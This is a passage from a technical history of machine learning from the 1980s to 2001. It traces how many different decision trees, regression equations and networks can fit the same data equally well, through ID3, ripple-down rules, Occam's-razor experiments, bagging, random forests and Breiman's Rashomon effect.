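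Another group compared three systems for diagnosing thyroid conditions. The hand-built system weighted three hormone tests by their reliability and classified the thyroid as normal, underactive or overactive. The researchers induced the other two systems, one from previously diagnosed cases and one from rules an expert had written. *Evaluation of the Use of Induction in the Development of a Medical Expert System* (1994) reports that both induced systems diagnosed a set of test cases better than the hand-built one, so the accuracies were again unequal. The researchers then tested the systems on every distinct combination of the indicating factors, instead of a sample of cases, and compared each system's diagnosis with the expert's.

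A test of this kind can reveal disagreements that do not appear in sampled cases. On the full list of eight combinations, the first clinic's rules "fever" and "rash" disagree on four. However, the test gives a combination that no patient ever has the same weight as the most common one, and the expert must judge hypothetical patients. The list also contains only the factors that the system records, so the test misses changes in anything else.

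The best example of two methods performing equally well comes from lending. Metfessel and O'Rorke describe a study by Carter and Catlett (1987) of 690 credit card applications, a field in which human assessors often contradict one another. On 200 applications held out for the final test, ID3 and the existing method each judged about 80 percent correctly, with no significant difference between them. A later version of the program, which prunes its trees, reached about 85 percent. Since ID3 and the existing method were each wrong on about 20 percent of the applications, they could have given opposite decisions on up to about 80 of the 200. The survey doesn't report how often they agreed on the same applicant, so it gives no measure of predictive multiplicity.

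Small training sets left even more room for hidden disagreement. In a Miami study from 1984 that the same survey describes, Expert-Ease, a commercial induction program, learned from 25 examples to sort patients with chest pain into heart attack, angina and other causes. It classified 47 of 50 further patients correctly. Six attributes allow at least 2⁶ = 64 combinations, so at least 39 were absent from the training examples, and the program's method of choosing rules determined how it classified them. In a critique that used Expert-Ease as its case study, Brian Bloomfield questioned whether induction could relieve the bottleneck and looked for criteria to identify the fields that suit it.

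Metfessel and O'Rorke add that expert systems in general were brittle, meaning that their accuracy dropped abruptly outside the narrow field they covered. Engineers of the period thus knew that rules could fail on unfamiliar cases, but they saw this as a defect of a particular system and usually responded by adding more rules. Comparing total scores could not show whether a second system with the same score would have failed in a different way.

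### Corrections that apply only where a rule failed

Adding rules to Garvan ES-1 was difficult because each new rule could interfere with the old ones. Paul Compton, who had worked on the system, and R. Jansen traced this problem to how experts respond when an engineer asks them for a rule. They argued that experts justify a conclusion rather than report how they reached it, and that the justification fits the case in front of them and the alternatives that seem plausible at that moment. An engineer who records the justification as a general rule removes the context that made it true. This would also explain why two good experts can state different rules for the same decision, since each is answering a slightly different question. According to Shaw and Gaines, Compton and Jansen regarded the diversity of experts' concepts as fundamental to how people turn data into knowledge.

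Their remedy, called ripple-down rules, stores each correction with its context. Suppose the clinic begins with two rules. The first labels patients with fever and rash "infected". The second labels patients with fever and recent travel "infected", and the program checks it only if the first does not apply. Everyone else is labeled "not infected". Then a patient arrives with fever and rash, and the laboratory finds no infection. The engineer shows the doctor the earlier patient for whom the first rule was written and asks how the new one differs. The doctor answers that the new patient has just started an antibiotic, which can cause both symptoms. The engineer adds "if the patient has just started an antibiotic, not infected" as an exception to the first rule, so the program checks it only for patients with fever and rash.

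The doctor only had to mention the antibiotic, because the exception is attached to the rule that already requires fever and rash. The engineer also has little to recheck, because the correction can change the diagnosis only for patients whom that rule covered. Compton and Jansen used this structure to reorganise Garvan ES-1, which by then had about 650 rules and produced some 6,000 interpretations a year.

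The ripple-down structure also builds in an inductive bias. An engineer with an ordinary list of rules might have put the antibiotic rule at the top, where it would apply to everyone. If no earlier patient had a fever, a recent journey and a new antibiotic but no rash, both versions label every patient on record correctly. When such a patient arrives, the ripple-down version labels them "infected" and the ordinary list labels them "not infected". The first label is right if the antibiotic imitates the infection only in patients with a rash, and the second is right if it also explains a fever without a rash. Compton and Jansen's argument supports keeping the correction narrow, because the doctor was speaking only about a patient with both symptoms, but it is not evidence about whether the new patient is infected.

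## Many decision trees from one table of cases, 1986 to 1996

With ripple-down rules, an expert supplied each new condition by comparing two patients, while tree-building programs of the same period chose every condition by applying a formula to the whole table of cases. Quinlan's *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) explained how ID3 does this and noted that there are usually many different trees that classify every case in a table correctly. Over the next ten years, researchers tried to measure how much it matters which of these trees a program returns.

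### How ID3 chooses an attribute

Quinlan's example is a table of 14 Saturday mornings, nine suitable for some unspecified activity and five unsuitable. Four attributes describe each morning: outlook (sunny, overcast or rain), temperature (hot, mild or cool), humidity (high or normal) and whether it is windy. ID3 picks one attribute, splits the mornings by its values, and repeats this within each group until every group contains only suitable or only unsuitable mornings.

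To pick the attribute, ID3 measures how mixed the labels in a group are. For a group with p suitable and n unsuitable mornings, the measure is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) log₂(n/(p+n)).

It is 0 bits when all the labels are the same and 1 bit when they divide evenly. The whole table scores I(9, 5) = 0.940. Outlook and humidity divide the mornings like this:

| Attribute | Value | Suitable | Unsuitable | I(p, n) |
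|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlook | sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Outlook | overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Outlook | rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |
| Humidity | high | 3 | 4 | 0.985 |
| Humidity | normal | 6 | 1 | 0.592 |

ID3 averages the groups' scores, weighting each group by its share of the mornings, and subtracts the result from 0.940. The difference is the information gain:

gain(outlook) = 0.940 − (5/14 × 0.971 + 4/14 × 0 + 5/14 × 0.971) = 0.246 bits

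gain(humidity) = 0.940 − (7/14 × 0.985 + 7/14 × 0.592) = 0.151 bits

Wind gains 0.048 bits and temperature 0.029, so outlook goes at the root (top) of the tree. The finished tree has three tests. Overcast mornings are suitable. Sunny mornings are suitable if humidity is normal, and rainy mornings are suitable if there is no wind.

Information gain favours attributes with many values, which exaggerates outlook's lead, since outlook has three values and humidity has two. Quinlan therefore proposed the gain ratio, which divides the gain by the information in the attribute's own values, about 1.58 bits for outlook and 1 bit for humidity. The scores become 0.156 for outlook and 0.151 for humidity. With so small a difference, adding or removing one case can change which attribute the program puts at the root. The rest of the tree then changes too, because the program makes every later choice within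 the groups that the root created.

Removing just one of the 14 mornings, an unsuitable one that was rainy, cool and windy with normal humidity, changes the tree. Humidity then gains 0.360 bits and outlook only 0.267, so humidity becomes the first test even without Quinlan's correction. The new tree labels every morning with normal humidity suitable. If humidity is high, it tests the outlook and then, for rain, the wind. Both this tree and the original have three tests and five leaves and classify the remaining 13 mornings correctly, so neither those mornings nor the number of tests favours either tree. They disagree only about rainy, windy mornings with normal humidity, such as the removed one, which the original tree classifies correctly.

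If we keep all 14 mornings and put humidity at the root anyway, the tree needs five tests instead of three, but it gives the same answer as ID3's tree for all 36 possible combinations of values. Changing the root can therefore change only a tree's form, or also its predictions for cases nobody has seen.

Two runs of ID3 on the same table can also produce different trees, because each run starts with a random subset of the cases. ID3 builds a tree from that subset, adds some of the cases the tree gets wrong, and builds again. The formula for choosing tests also affects the tree. For a chess task with 551 positions, the gain ratio produced a tree of 143 nodes (tests and leaves together), while the smallest previously known tree had 175.

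When two trees are both correct on the training cases, Quinlan thought it sensible to prefer the simpler one because it was "more likely to capture structure inherent in the problem" and should therefore classify more unseen cases correctly. He called this a commonsense application of Occam's razor. He also cited upper bounds on expected error, derived by Pearl and by himself, that rise with a model's complexity. These bounds limit how badly a simple tree can do, but they do not imply that a more complex tree will do worse.

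### Splits chosen by formula and splits chosen at random

If simpler trees predict better, a formula that produces simpler trees should also improve accuracy. In *An Empirical Comparison of Selection Measures for Decision-Tree Induction*, Mingers (1989) tested ten formulas and variants, and a control that picked each attribute at random. He used four data sets: the degree results of 186 business students, the recurrence of breast cancer in 286 patients, 150 iris flowers, and 300 simulated digits on a faulty display. He split each set nine times into 70 percent training cases and 30 percent test cases. He pruned each tree, cutting off branches with little statistical support.

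| Data set | Leaves before pruning (formulas / random) | Error before pruning (formulas / random) | Error after pruning (formulas / random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree results | 72.1 / 111.1 | 50.5% / 48.9% | 37.6% / 36.7% |
| Faulty digits | 48.6 / 53.8 | 33.8% / 35.9% | 34.3% / 37.7% |
| Breast cancer | 74.5 / 148.2 | 32.3% / 34.8% | 23.8% / 27.5% |
| Irises | 10.3 / 23.0 | 7.2% / 7.9% | 5.7% / 6.7% |

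Random choice roughly doubled the size of the unpruned trees for cancer and irises, but the differences in error were not statistically significant. Mingers concluded that the choice of formula affects a tree's size but not its accuracy. All the trees classified the training cases correctly wherever the data allowed it, and he argued that a large tree would do as well as a small one on similar new data.

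After pruning, however, random choice had the higher error on three of the four data sets, and Mingers had used the test cases to decide how far to prune, which he acknowledged made them less than independent. Buntine and Niblett (1992), in *A Further Comparison of Splitting Rules for Decision-Tree Induction*, repeated the comparison on 12 data sets, with separate cases for growing, pruning and testing. Random choice did significantly worse on 11 of the 12 than the Gini index, a standard formula from a 1984 book by Breiman and three colleagues. Its error was 7.4 percent against 1.0 for thyroid disease and 8.8 percent against 1.4 for poisonous mushrooms. The exception was breast cancer, where the Gini trees barely improved on always predicting the more common outcome, which left little accuracy for random choice to lose. When Buntine and Niblett measured error on the pruning cases, as Mingers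 had done, they got roughly his results.

Liu and White (1994), in *The Importance of Attribute Selection Measures in Decision Tree Induction*, explained why choosing attributes at random makes trees less accurate. They generated data in which one attribute carried information about the label and the others were noise. With one noise attribute, trees grown by random choice classified 77.0 percent of cases correctly, and trees grown using information gain classified 78.0 percent correctly. With 80 noise attributes, accuracy fell to 52.7 percent for random choice, close to chance, and to 75.6 percent for information gain. At that point the randomly grown trees tested the informative attribute for fewer than 2 percent of cases.

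These experiments do not contradict Mingers's result for sensible formulas. Buntine and Niblett could not distinguish information gain from the Gini index on any of their 12 data sets. On an artificial problem in which 10 percent of the labels were wrong, each formula's trees misclassified about 22 percent of new cases, so trees from the two formulas could have disagreed on as many as 44 percent. Neither Mingers nor Buntine and Niblett reported how often two trees disagreed about the same case. On the mushroom data, the two formulas' trees had identical average sizes and errors, which suggests that both formulas mostly grew the same trees.

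### Every tree that fits

Quinlan had considered generating all the correct trees and selecting the simplest, but he thought this was feasible only for small tasks. Murphy and Pazzani (1994), in *Exploring the Decision Forest*, did it for small tasks on a massively parallel computer. Their "decision forest" is the set of all trees that classify every training case correctly, much like a version space whose rules are trees. To include only trees that a program like ID3 could have built, they required every test to divide the training cases that reached it and allowed no further tests on cases that all had the same label.

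Their main experiment used five yes-or-no attributes, A, B, X, Y and Z. A case was positive if X, Y and Z were all true, or if A and B were both true. This makes 11 of the 32 possible cases positive, and a tree needs at least eight tests to express the rule. In each of 100 trials, Murphy and Pazzani drew 20 of the 32 cases for training, built every consistent tree, and tested it on the other 12. Some of the average counts were as follows:

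| Tests in the tree | Consistent trees | Of these, correct on all 12 unseen cases |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 27.6 | 0 |
| 8 | 377.0 | 17.8 |
| 10 | 1,799.9 | 50.2 |
| 13 | 5,068.9 | 66.6 |
| 16 | 1,910.6 | 14.8 |
| 19 | 113.8 | 0 |

Summed over all tree sizes, the averages suggest more than 20,000 consistent trees for a typical table of 20 cases. With 12 cases left open, only 2¹² = 4,096 labellings fit the table, so on average several trees make the same predictions and differ only in form. The correct rule alone can be written as 72 different trees with eight tests.

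The trees' errors on the unseen cases varied widely, and some trees made none. Every tree with fewer than eight tests was wrong on at least one of the 12 cases, because no tree that small can express the rule. From seven tests to 16, average error rose steadily with size, consistent with Quinlan's argument. But among the smallest trees, those with five tests were on average more accurate than those with four, and those with seven were more accurate than those with six. Error fell again among the few very large trees.

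Unlucky samples may partly explain why very small trees did worse, but the pattern remained when Murphy and Pazzani tested for this. If nearly all 20 training cases are negative, a tiny tree fits them and then fails on the remaining cases, which are mostly positive. Murphy and Pazzani found higher errors for training sets that allowed smaller trees. But when they kept only the 69 trials with a reasonably typical mix of cases, trees with four tests still did worse than trees with five. The pattern also remained when they guaranteed training cases for every leaf of a correct tree. Drawing the training and test cases independently from the same 32 meant that many test cases had already appeared in training, which lowered the errors but did not change their general pattern.

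They also trained on 31 of the 32 cases and tested on the one left out. A consistent tree with fewer than eight tests must get that case wrong, so its error is 100 percent. This design makes small trees look bad almost by definition, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary learning problems.

The other results were mixed. For two simpler rules, "A" and "A and B", the smallest trees were the most accurate, although error did not rise steadily with size. For an artificial task with eight yes-or-no attributes, trees with four tests were on average 4 percent less accurate than trees with five. Of the two real data sets, the one on lenses, with 24 cases, also showed that the smallest trees are not always the most accurate. In the other, on space shuttle landings, with 277 cases, error rose steadily with size.

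These averages compare all trees of one size with all trees of another, but a program must choose among the trees that fit a single table. Murphy and Pazzani therefore ran 1,000 more trials on the rule that needs eight tests and compared consistent trees in pairs. The smaller of two randomly chosen trees was more likely to be the more accurate, and its advantage usually grew with the difference in size. The smallest tree also tended to be more accurate than a randomly chosen larger one. Preferring small trees was therefore better than preferring large ones, even for a rule that no small tree could express.

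Choosing the tree size according to the size of the smallest consistent tree would have done better still. In the 300 of 1,000 trials where the smallest consistent tree had four tests, trees with five tests were the most likely to be the most accurate. In the 351 trials where it had five, the best choice was to keep it. In the 211 trials where it had six, a randomly chosen tree with eight tests was more accurate than the smallest tree with probability 0.560 and equally accurate with probability 0.208. The smallest consistent tree was as large as the smallest correct one in only one of the 1,000 trials.

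Murphy and Pazzani did not recommend this policy for general use, because it depends on the rule they chose. They concluded that the best preference depends on which rules a learner is likely to encounter. Someone who knows nothing about this should still prefer simple trees, they argued, because there are so many complex trees that a general preference for them is unlikely to find an accurate one. They also conceded that their training sets might have been too small to learn the rule.

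### Larger trees that predict better

Murphy and Pazzani's evidence came mostly from artificial rules. Webb (1996) looked for a way to make trees more complex and more accurate on ordinary data. In *Further Experimental Evidence against the Utility of Occam's Razor*, he set out to refute the claim that if two plausible classifiers perform identically on the training set, the simpler one should classify more new cases correctly. He took "identically" to mean that both give the same answer for every training case.

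His method starts from a tree built by C4.5, Quinlan's successor to ID3. C4.5 stops splitting once the tree accounts well enough for the training cases, so a leaf can cover large regions that contain no training cases. *Inferring Decision Trees* points out that a tree gives a label to any object, even one outside the original data. A new case in one of these empty regions therefore gets a label that is a by-product of how C4.5 grouped the training cases elsewhere.

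Webb illustrates this with ten cases and two measurements, A and B. The three positive cases all have A at 5 or below, and the seven negative cases all have A above 5. C4.5 therefore splits once, at A = 5, and labels everything at or below it positive. But all five cases with B above 5 are negative, so no training case has both a low A and a high B. A new case with both would resemble the three positive cases in A and five of the negative cases in B.

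To compare such evidence, Webb used the estimate

support = (P + 1) / (T + 2),

where T is the number of cases in a group and P the number with the proposed label. Three positives out of three give 4/5 = 0.80, and five negatives out of five give 6/7 ≈ 0.86, so the negative label has more support. Webb's program, C4.5X, then adds a branch that labels the empty region negative. It adds at most one branch to each leaf, and only in regions that contain no training cases, so the old and new trees agree on the whole training set. If the training set did include a negative case with low A and high B, C4.5X could not relabel the region, even though the evidence for doing so would be stronger.

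Webb ran both programs on 13 data sets, each divided at random 100 times into 80 percent training and 20 percent test cases. These are some of the results before pruning:

| Data set | Nodes, C4.5 | Nodes, C4.5X | Accuracy, C4.5 | Accuracy, C4.5X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland heart disease | 66.7 | 100.2 | 72.8% | 74.4% |
| Diabetes | 164.8 | 238.8 | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Glass types | 43.0 | 69.7 | 74.0% | 75.3% |
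| Underactive thyroid | 29.4 | 47.5 | 99.51% | 99.46% |

The larger trees had higher average accuracy on 12 of the 13 data sets, both before and after pruning. Their accuracy was significantly higher in 15 of the 26 comparisons and significantly lower in two, both on the underactive-thyroid data.

Trees that agree on every training case can differ in accuracy because some new cases fall in regions that contained no training cases. In the heart-disease data, each test set has about 61 patients, so a gain of 1.6 percentage points is about one more patient classified correctly. The two trees therefore disagreed on at least 1.6 percent of new patients. Those patients came from the same source as the training cases, so the label C4.5X gave to a region that was empty in the source as well could not affect the test results.

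The 26 comparisons are weaker evidence than 26 independent ones would be. Each data set appears twice, once with pruned and once with unpruned trees. Three of the data sets describe the same 3,772 thyroid patients with different labels, and the 100 random divisions reuse the same cases. Even so, almost all the gains are in the same direction. The added branches made most trees about half again as large.

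### Replies in defence of simplicity

Webb's result is compatible with Murphy and Pazzani's finding that the smaller of two random trees is usually more accurate, because C4.5X adds a branch only where neighbouring cases support it, rather than picking a larger tree at random. Webb said his results don't justify complexity for its own sake. He didn't object to pruning either, and on eight of the 13 data sets, adding branches to pruned trees gave better accuracy than adding them to unpruned ones.

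A 1987 theorem by Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth offered a theoretical defence of preferring simple rules. It gives simple rules the same kind of guarantee as the "and" language, because they too form a small set. Murphy and Pazzani accepted the theorem but pointed out that it does not rank a simple rule above other consistent rules outside the set. Webb added that such proofs apply to any small set of rules a learner favours, and cited arguments that they support a preference for complex classifiers equally well. The guarantee comes from the size of the set, so a small set of complicated trees would have it too.

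Another defence of preferring simplicity is that real learning tasks favour it. Schaffer proved in 1994 that no inductive bias beats any other over all possible learning tasks, so a preference for simplicity can help only if real tasks are a special selection. Rao, Gordon and Spears argued in 1995 that they are. Webb agreed, because people choose the tasks and try to record attributes that relate to the label in ways a program can express. Experiments also gave simplicity some support. In work that Webb summarises, Murphy found in 1995 that a preference for simple trees did well when the true rule was simple, and a preference for complex trees did well when it was complex. Simple trees also beat the average consistent tree when the data contained irrelevant attributes. Holte found in 1993 that very simple rules came within a few percentage points of complex trees on several common data sets,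 though Webb replied that the simple rules were never more accurate.

Any measure of simplicity also depends on the language in which the rules are written. Webb gave the example of a rule for ages 20 to 40 and a longer one for "20 to 30 or 30 to 40". Both cover the same people, so they are equally accurate. Size can predict accuracy only if it correlates with something else, such as how many cases a rule covers or how plausible it was beforehand. Webb suggested that such correlations explain the apparent success of Occam's razor. He still thought people had good practical reasons to choose a simple tree, since it is easier to understand and use.

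### Keeping several trees

Kwok and Carter (1990), in *Multiple Decision Trees*, modified ID3 to build a small number of good trees in each of two domains, and averaged the trees' predictions instead of choosing a single tree. The average usually did better than any individual tree, including the one from the original ID3. Averaging worked best when the trees had different structures.

Averaging trees can help when they make different errors. Suppose three trees are each wrong on 20 percent of cases and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when at least two trees are wrong, which has probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. If all three are wrong on the same cases, the vote is still wrong on 20 percent. Combining trees with different structures is therefore useful only when their predictions differ. The outlook-first and humidity-first trees for Quinlan's 14 mornings have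 different structures but would always make the same predictions.

Gams (1989) applied a similar idea to rules in *New Measurements Highlight the Importance of Redundant Knowledge*. A redundant rule covers cases that other rules already cover, so a program that seeks the smallest rule set would discard it. Gams found that keeping such rules improved classification. *Knowledge Acquisition via Knowledge Integration* (Brazdil and Torgo, 1990) combined several separately induced theories into one that performed considerably better than the theories it came from. This approach resembles merging several experts' rules, except that measured performance, instead of negotiation, guides what is included.

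Webb noticed a link between these methods and his own. When a system holds several trees or rule sets, a new case in a region without training cases usually falls under several leaves or rules. Some of these systems use the one with the most support in the training data, so they can use evidence from neighbouring regions, as C4.5X does, without adding branches to any tree. However, a user must read several trees to understand one decision. Breiman later made this conflict between accuracy and simplicity central to his account of bagging and random forests.

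### A tree grown on clean records

Averaging trees cannot supply cases missing from the source of the data, and nearly all of these experiments tested trees on cases from the same source as the training data. Murphy and Pazzani's 12 test cases were combinations absent from the training set, but they had been left out at random. At the first clinic, by contrast, patients with only a fever are missing because of how patients reach the clinic.

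In his 1986 paper, Quinlan built a decision tree that was correct on clean chess data. He then corrupted the attributes of the cases it had to classify, as might happen when a rule designed in a laboratory is used in the field. At higher levels of corruption, this tree did worse than an imperfect tree grown from data corrupted to a similar degree.

Quinlan's explanation relies on his program's ability to leave out attributes that looked irrelevant. Suppose 65 percent of cases have one label and 35 percent the other, and noise has made the attributes useless. A tree that still tests them gives answers unrelated to the correct labels. If it gives the two labels in the same 65 to 35 proportions, it is wrong on 2 × 0.65 × 0.35 = 45.5 percent of cases. When the program is trained on the corrupted data, it finds no relevant attribute, so its tree always gives the more common label and is wrong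 on only 35 percent. On clean cases, the first tree would have been more accurate. Quinlan advised against removing noise from the attributes of training cases if those attributes would be just as noisy when people used the tree.

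## Breiman's Rashomon effect, 1996 to 2001

Removing one of the 14 Saturday mornings made Quinlan's formula pick a different root for its tree. Leo Breiman, a Berkeley statistician who had co-written the 1984 book on decision trees, made this sensitivity a research subject. In *Heuristics of Instability and Stabilization in Model Selection* (1996), he calls a procedure unstable if a small change in the data can cause large changes in the models it returns. This happens when many different models have nearly the same error, because a slight change in the data is then enough to give a different model the lowest error.

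### Small changes that switch the model

The mechanism is simplest to see in linear regression, which predicts a number by multiplying each variable by a coefficient and adding the results. An analyst with 30 variables often wants an equation that uses only a few of them, and subset selection looks for the few that fit the records best. Suppose two variables, x₁ and x₂, are uncorrelated and on the same scale, and ordinary regression gives them coefficients of 1.00 and 0.98. An analyst who wants only one variable gets the equation y = 1.00x₁. If correcting a few records changes the coefficients to 0.98 and 1.00, the equation becomes y = 1.00x₂. Ridge regression keeps every variable but shrinks the coefficients, so its equation changes little. With a penalty that halves the coefficients, it goes from 0.50x₁ + 0.49x₂ to 0.49x₁ + 0.50x₂.

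Breiman had drawn this contrast between the two kinds of regression in *Better Subset Regression Using the Nonnegative Garrote* (1995). In 1996 he added decision trees and neural networks to the unstable methods. He classed k-nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts from the recorded cases most similar to the new one, as stable.

To show the effect on accuracy, Breiman simulated 60 cases with 30 variables, left out one case at a time, and had a program choose a six-variable equation each time. The 60 equations fitted the data almost equally well, but their distance from the true relationship, which he knew because he had generated the data, varied about ten times as much as their fit. So they were equally good only on the training cases, whereas the Rashomon effect, as he later defined it, also covers models that perform equally well on a test set.

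Instability also makes it harder to decide how many variables to use. Breiman compared equations chosen by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing, with those that could be chosen with an unlimited test set. Over 500 simulated data sets, using cross-validation instead of the unlimited test set added an average of 10.5 to the error of subset selection and 3.6 to that of ridge regression, on a scale where unavoidable noise accounts for 60. To reduce this extra error, he added random noise to the recorded outcomes, selected a new equation, repeated this 50 times and averaged the equations. The extra error of subset selection fell to 4.9. The averaged equation was more stable, but it generally used many more variables than any of the equations that went into it.

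### Bagging and random forests

*Bagging Predictors* (Breiman, 1996) showed how to apply averaging to any learning method. Bagging is short for "bootstrap aggregating". A program draws N cases at random from a table of N cases, putting each one back before the next draw. Some cases appear several times and others not at all, and with a large table about 63 percent appear at least once. The program grows a tree on this sample, repeats the procedure, say, 50 times, and takes the most common prediction among the 50 trees.

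Voting improves accuracy when most trees predict the more likely class, but it can make a poor classifier worse when most do not. Suppose 90 percent of patients with certain symptoms have an infection, and a tree grown on a random set of records labels such patients infected with probability 0.6. A single tree is then right for 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 percent of them. A vote among many trees grown on independent sets of records almost always comes out "infected", which is right for 90 percent, the best any method can do. If the probability were 0.4, a single tree would be right for 42 percent of these patients and the vote for only 10 percent.

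Bagging draws its bootstrap samples from a single set of records, so they only approximate new samples, and this loses some accuracy. The gain from voting usually outweighs the loss when the method is unstable, but a stable method gains little, and bagging can make it slightly less accurate. In one of Breiman's simulations, bagging improved regression equations with few variables but made those that used nearly all 30 less accurate.

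Breiman mentioned Kwok and Carter's voting trees as earlier work somewhat similar to bagging, and Quinlan edited Breiman's article for the journal, so this line of work was connected to the tree-building research of the 1980s.

Random forests add a second source of variety. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) has each tree choose every new test from a random subset of the variables, perhaps a handful out of 20. A variable that would otherwise be chosen almost every time is then often unavailable, so the trees differ more. The forest's error depends on how accurate the individual trees are and how strongly they correlate.

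The bagging figures below come from the 1996 article. The random forest figures come from "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (Breiman, 2001), which named the Rashomon effect. One of the data sets is a version of the soybean cases.

| Data set | Single tree, error | 50 bagged trees, error | Random forest, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 11.2% | 7.9% | 5.5% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% |
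| Glass types | 30.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% |
| Soybean diseases | 8.6% | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
| Shuttle | 0.062% | 0.014% | 0.007% |

For the first four data sets, Breiman averaged the errors over 100 random divisions into 90 percent training and 10 percent test cases. The shuttle set has 14,500 test cases, so its error rates amount to about nine, two and one misclassified cases. Voting helped least on the diabetes data. Breiman suspected that the trees were already close to the lowest achievable error there, since the best of 22 methods in an earlier comparison was wrong on 22.3 percent of cases.

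### What averaging cannot remove

A short calculation shows why random forests try to make trees less alike. Let B models each predict a number for the same case. Over repeated draws of the training data and of the random choices in growing the trees, let each prediction have variance s, and let any two have correlation r. Their covariance is then rs. The variance of the sum contains B variances and B(B − 1) covariances, and averaging divides it by B²:

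variance of the average = (Bs + B(B − 1)rs) / B² = rs + (1 − r)s/B.

With s = 1, r = 0.3 and B = 50, this gives 0.3 + 0.7/50 = 0.314. One model alone has a variance of 1, so averaging removes more than two thirds of it. But a forest of 500 models still has a variance of 0.3014, and adding more models can't bring it below 0.3. The models share this remaining variation, for instance because they all learned from the same records. As *Random Forests as Statistical Procedures* (2026) notes, researchers have long recognised that correlation between the models limits how much averaging can reduce variance.

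Restricting each test to a few variables usually makes the single tree worse, but it can improve the average. If the restriction raises s to 1.2 and lowers r to 0.1, the average of 50 models has a variance of 0.12 + 1.08/50 = 0.142, less than half the earlier figure.

Variance measures how much a prediction changes from one training set to another, so it does not include mistakes that every training set from the same source would produce. At the first clinic, fever and rash separate the patients equally well, and every bootstrap sample from its records preserves the tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first attribute in the table, all 50 trees may test fever, and the forest will label a patient with only a fever "infected" by 50 votes to none. If it breaks ties at random, about half of the trees will test rash, and the vote will be close to 25 to 25. Both forests are right about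 every patient at the first clinic. A doctor who sees the second forest's vote count, and not just the winning label, can tell that the label for the unfamiliar patient is doubtful. Growing more trees would bring the vote closer to an even split but would not make the label more reliable.

### Two cultures

Breiman left academic probability theory, worked as a consultant for thirteen years, and joined Berkeley's statistics department in 1980. He then found that almost every article in the leading theoretical journal began by assuming a formula for how the data had arisen. He called this the data modelling culture and guessed that it included 98 percent of statisticians. Its members assume, for example, that an outcome is a weighted sum of some variables plus random noise. They estimate the weights, test whether the model fits, and draw conclusions about the world from the weights. Members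 of the other culture, algorithmic modelling, treat the process behind the data as unknown. They look for any function that predicts well, such as a neural network or a forest, and judge it by its accuracy on cases not used to fit it.

The multiplicity of good models was part of Breiman's case against the data modeling culture. He asked readers to imagine two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the usual tests but lead to different conclusions about the process that produced the data. The tests cannot show which model is right, because they only accept or reject each one, and with many variables they accept too many models. When Breiman simulated a seven-variable problem whose true relationship was curved, the standard tests did not reject a linear model until the curvature was extreme.

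Breiman acknowledged that others had noticed this before him. He quoted a 1989 textbook in which McCullagh and Nelder warned that data will "often point with almost equal emphasis on several possible models" and asked statisticians to accept this. Mountain and Hsiao wrote in the same year that it is hard to formulate one model that covers all its rivals, and that tests of whether a model does so rely on theory for very large samples.

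These sources are statistical. The article's reference list includes neither Mitchell's work on version spaces nor Murphy and Pazzani's count of consistent trees, though both concern the many models that can fit the same cases. In the mid-1970s, while Mitchell's colleagues at Stanford were inducing rules from mass spectra, Breiman was also using mass spectra, to predict whether a compound contained chlorine. He designed 1,500 yes-or-no questions, and a program used them with data on 30,000 compounds to build a decision tree that was 95 percent accurate. But he reached the Rashomon effect through work on regression and instability, apparently without drawing on the version-space literature.

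### Equations, trees and a small neural net

In Breiman's retelling of the film *Rashomon*, four witnesses report the same facts in court but tell very different stories. In his definition of the effect, the stories correspond to different equations from one class of functions that have about the same minimum error rate.

His first example is subset selection with 30 variables. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of them, which he rounds to about 140,000. He states that there are generally many five-variable equations whose error is within 1 percent of the lowest, and prints three to show what this could look like:

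y = 2.1 + 3.8x₃ − 0.6x₈ + 83.2x₁₂ − 2.1x₁₇ + 3.2x₂₇

y = −8.9 + 4.6x₅ + 0.01x₆ + 12.0x₁₅ + 17.5x₂₁ + 0.2x₂₂

y = −76.7 + 9.3x₂ + 22.0x₇ − 13.2x₈ + 3.4x₁₁ + 7.2x₂₈

The three equations use 14 different variables, and only x₈ appears in more than one, so each suggests a different set of influences on y. They are illustrations; Breiman calls them "possible pictures" and names no data set. For the claim about equations within 1 percent, he cites his 1996 article on instability, which explains why such near-ties cause trouble but does not count them.

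In the other two examples, Breiman reported experiments very briefly. When he removed a random 2 to 3 percent of the training cases, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, each time from new small random weights. The runs reached 32 distinct minima, meaning settings of the weights that small adjustments don't improve. He wrote that each gave a different picture and that all had about equal test error. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledged this experiment in their 2020 study of deep networks.

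Breiman gives no error rates for the trees or the networks, does not describe the data, and does not explain how he decided that two minima were distinct. The last omission matters because two sets of weights can look different but compute the same function, since a network's hidden units, which do its intermediate calculations, can swap places without changing any prediction. His remark about different pictures suggests that he looked at more than the weights, but his two-sentence account is too short to confirm this.

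In all three examples, the models have equal error but different descriptions, so they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman did not report how often two of the models disagreed about the same case, or test any of them under a distribution shift. He described the theory of algorithmic modelling as making a single assumption, that all the data come independently from one unknown distribution.

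### Two variables that stand in for each other

Breiman's fullest example uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each patient. A physician at Stanford had concluded that variables 6, 12, 14 and 19 were the important ones. Diaconis and Efron checked this in 1983 by repeating a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples. None of the four was selected in more than 60 percent of the samples, so they warned readers not to take the choice too seriously.

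Breiman compared logistic regression and a random forest on the same patients, and the two methods identified different variables as important. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of variables into a probability, identified variables 7 and 11 and was wrong on 17.4 percent of held-out patients. The random forest identified variables 12 and 17 and was wrong on 12.3 percent. Predicting that every patient survives would have been wrong on 20.6 percent. To measure a variable's importance in the forest, the program shuffled that variable's values among the patients that a tree had not learned from and recorded how much the error rose. Forests that used only variable 12 or only variable 17 were each wrong on 14.3 percent of patients, and a forest that used both did no better.

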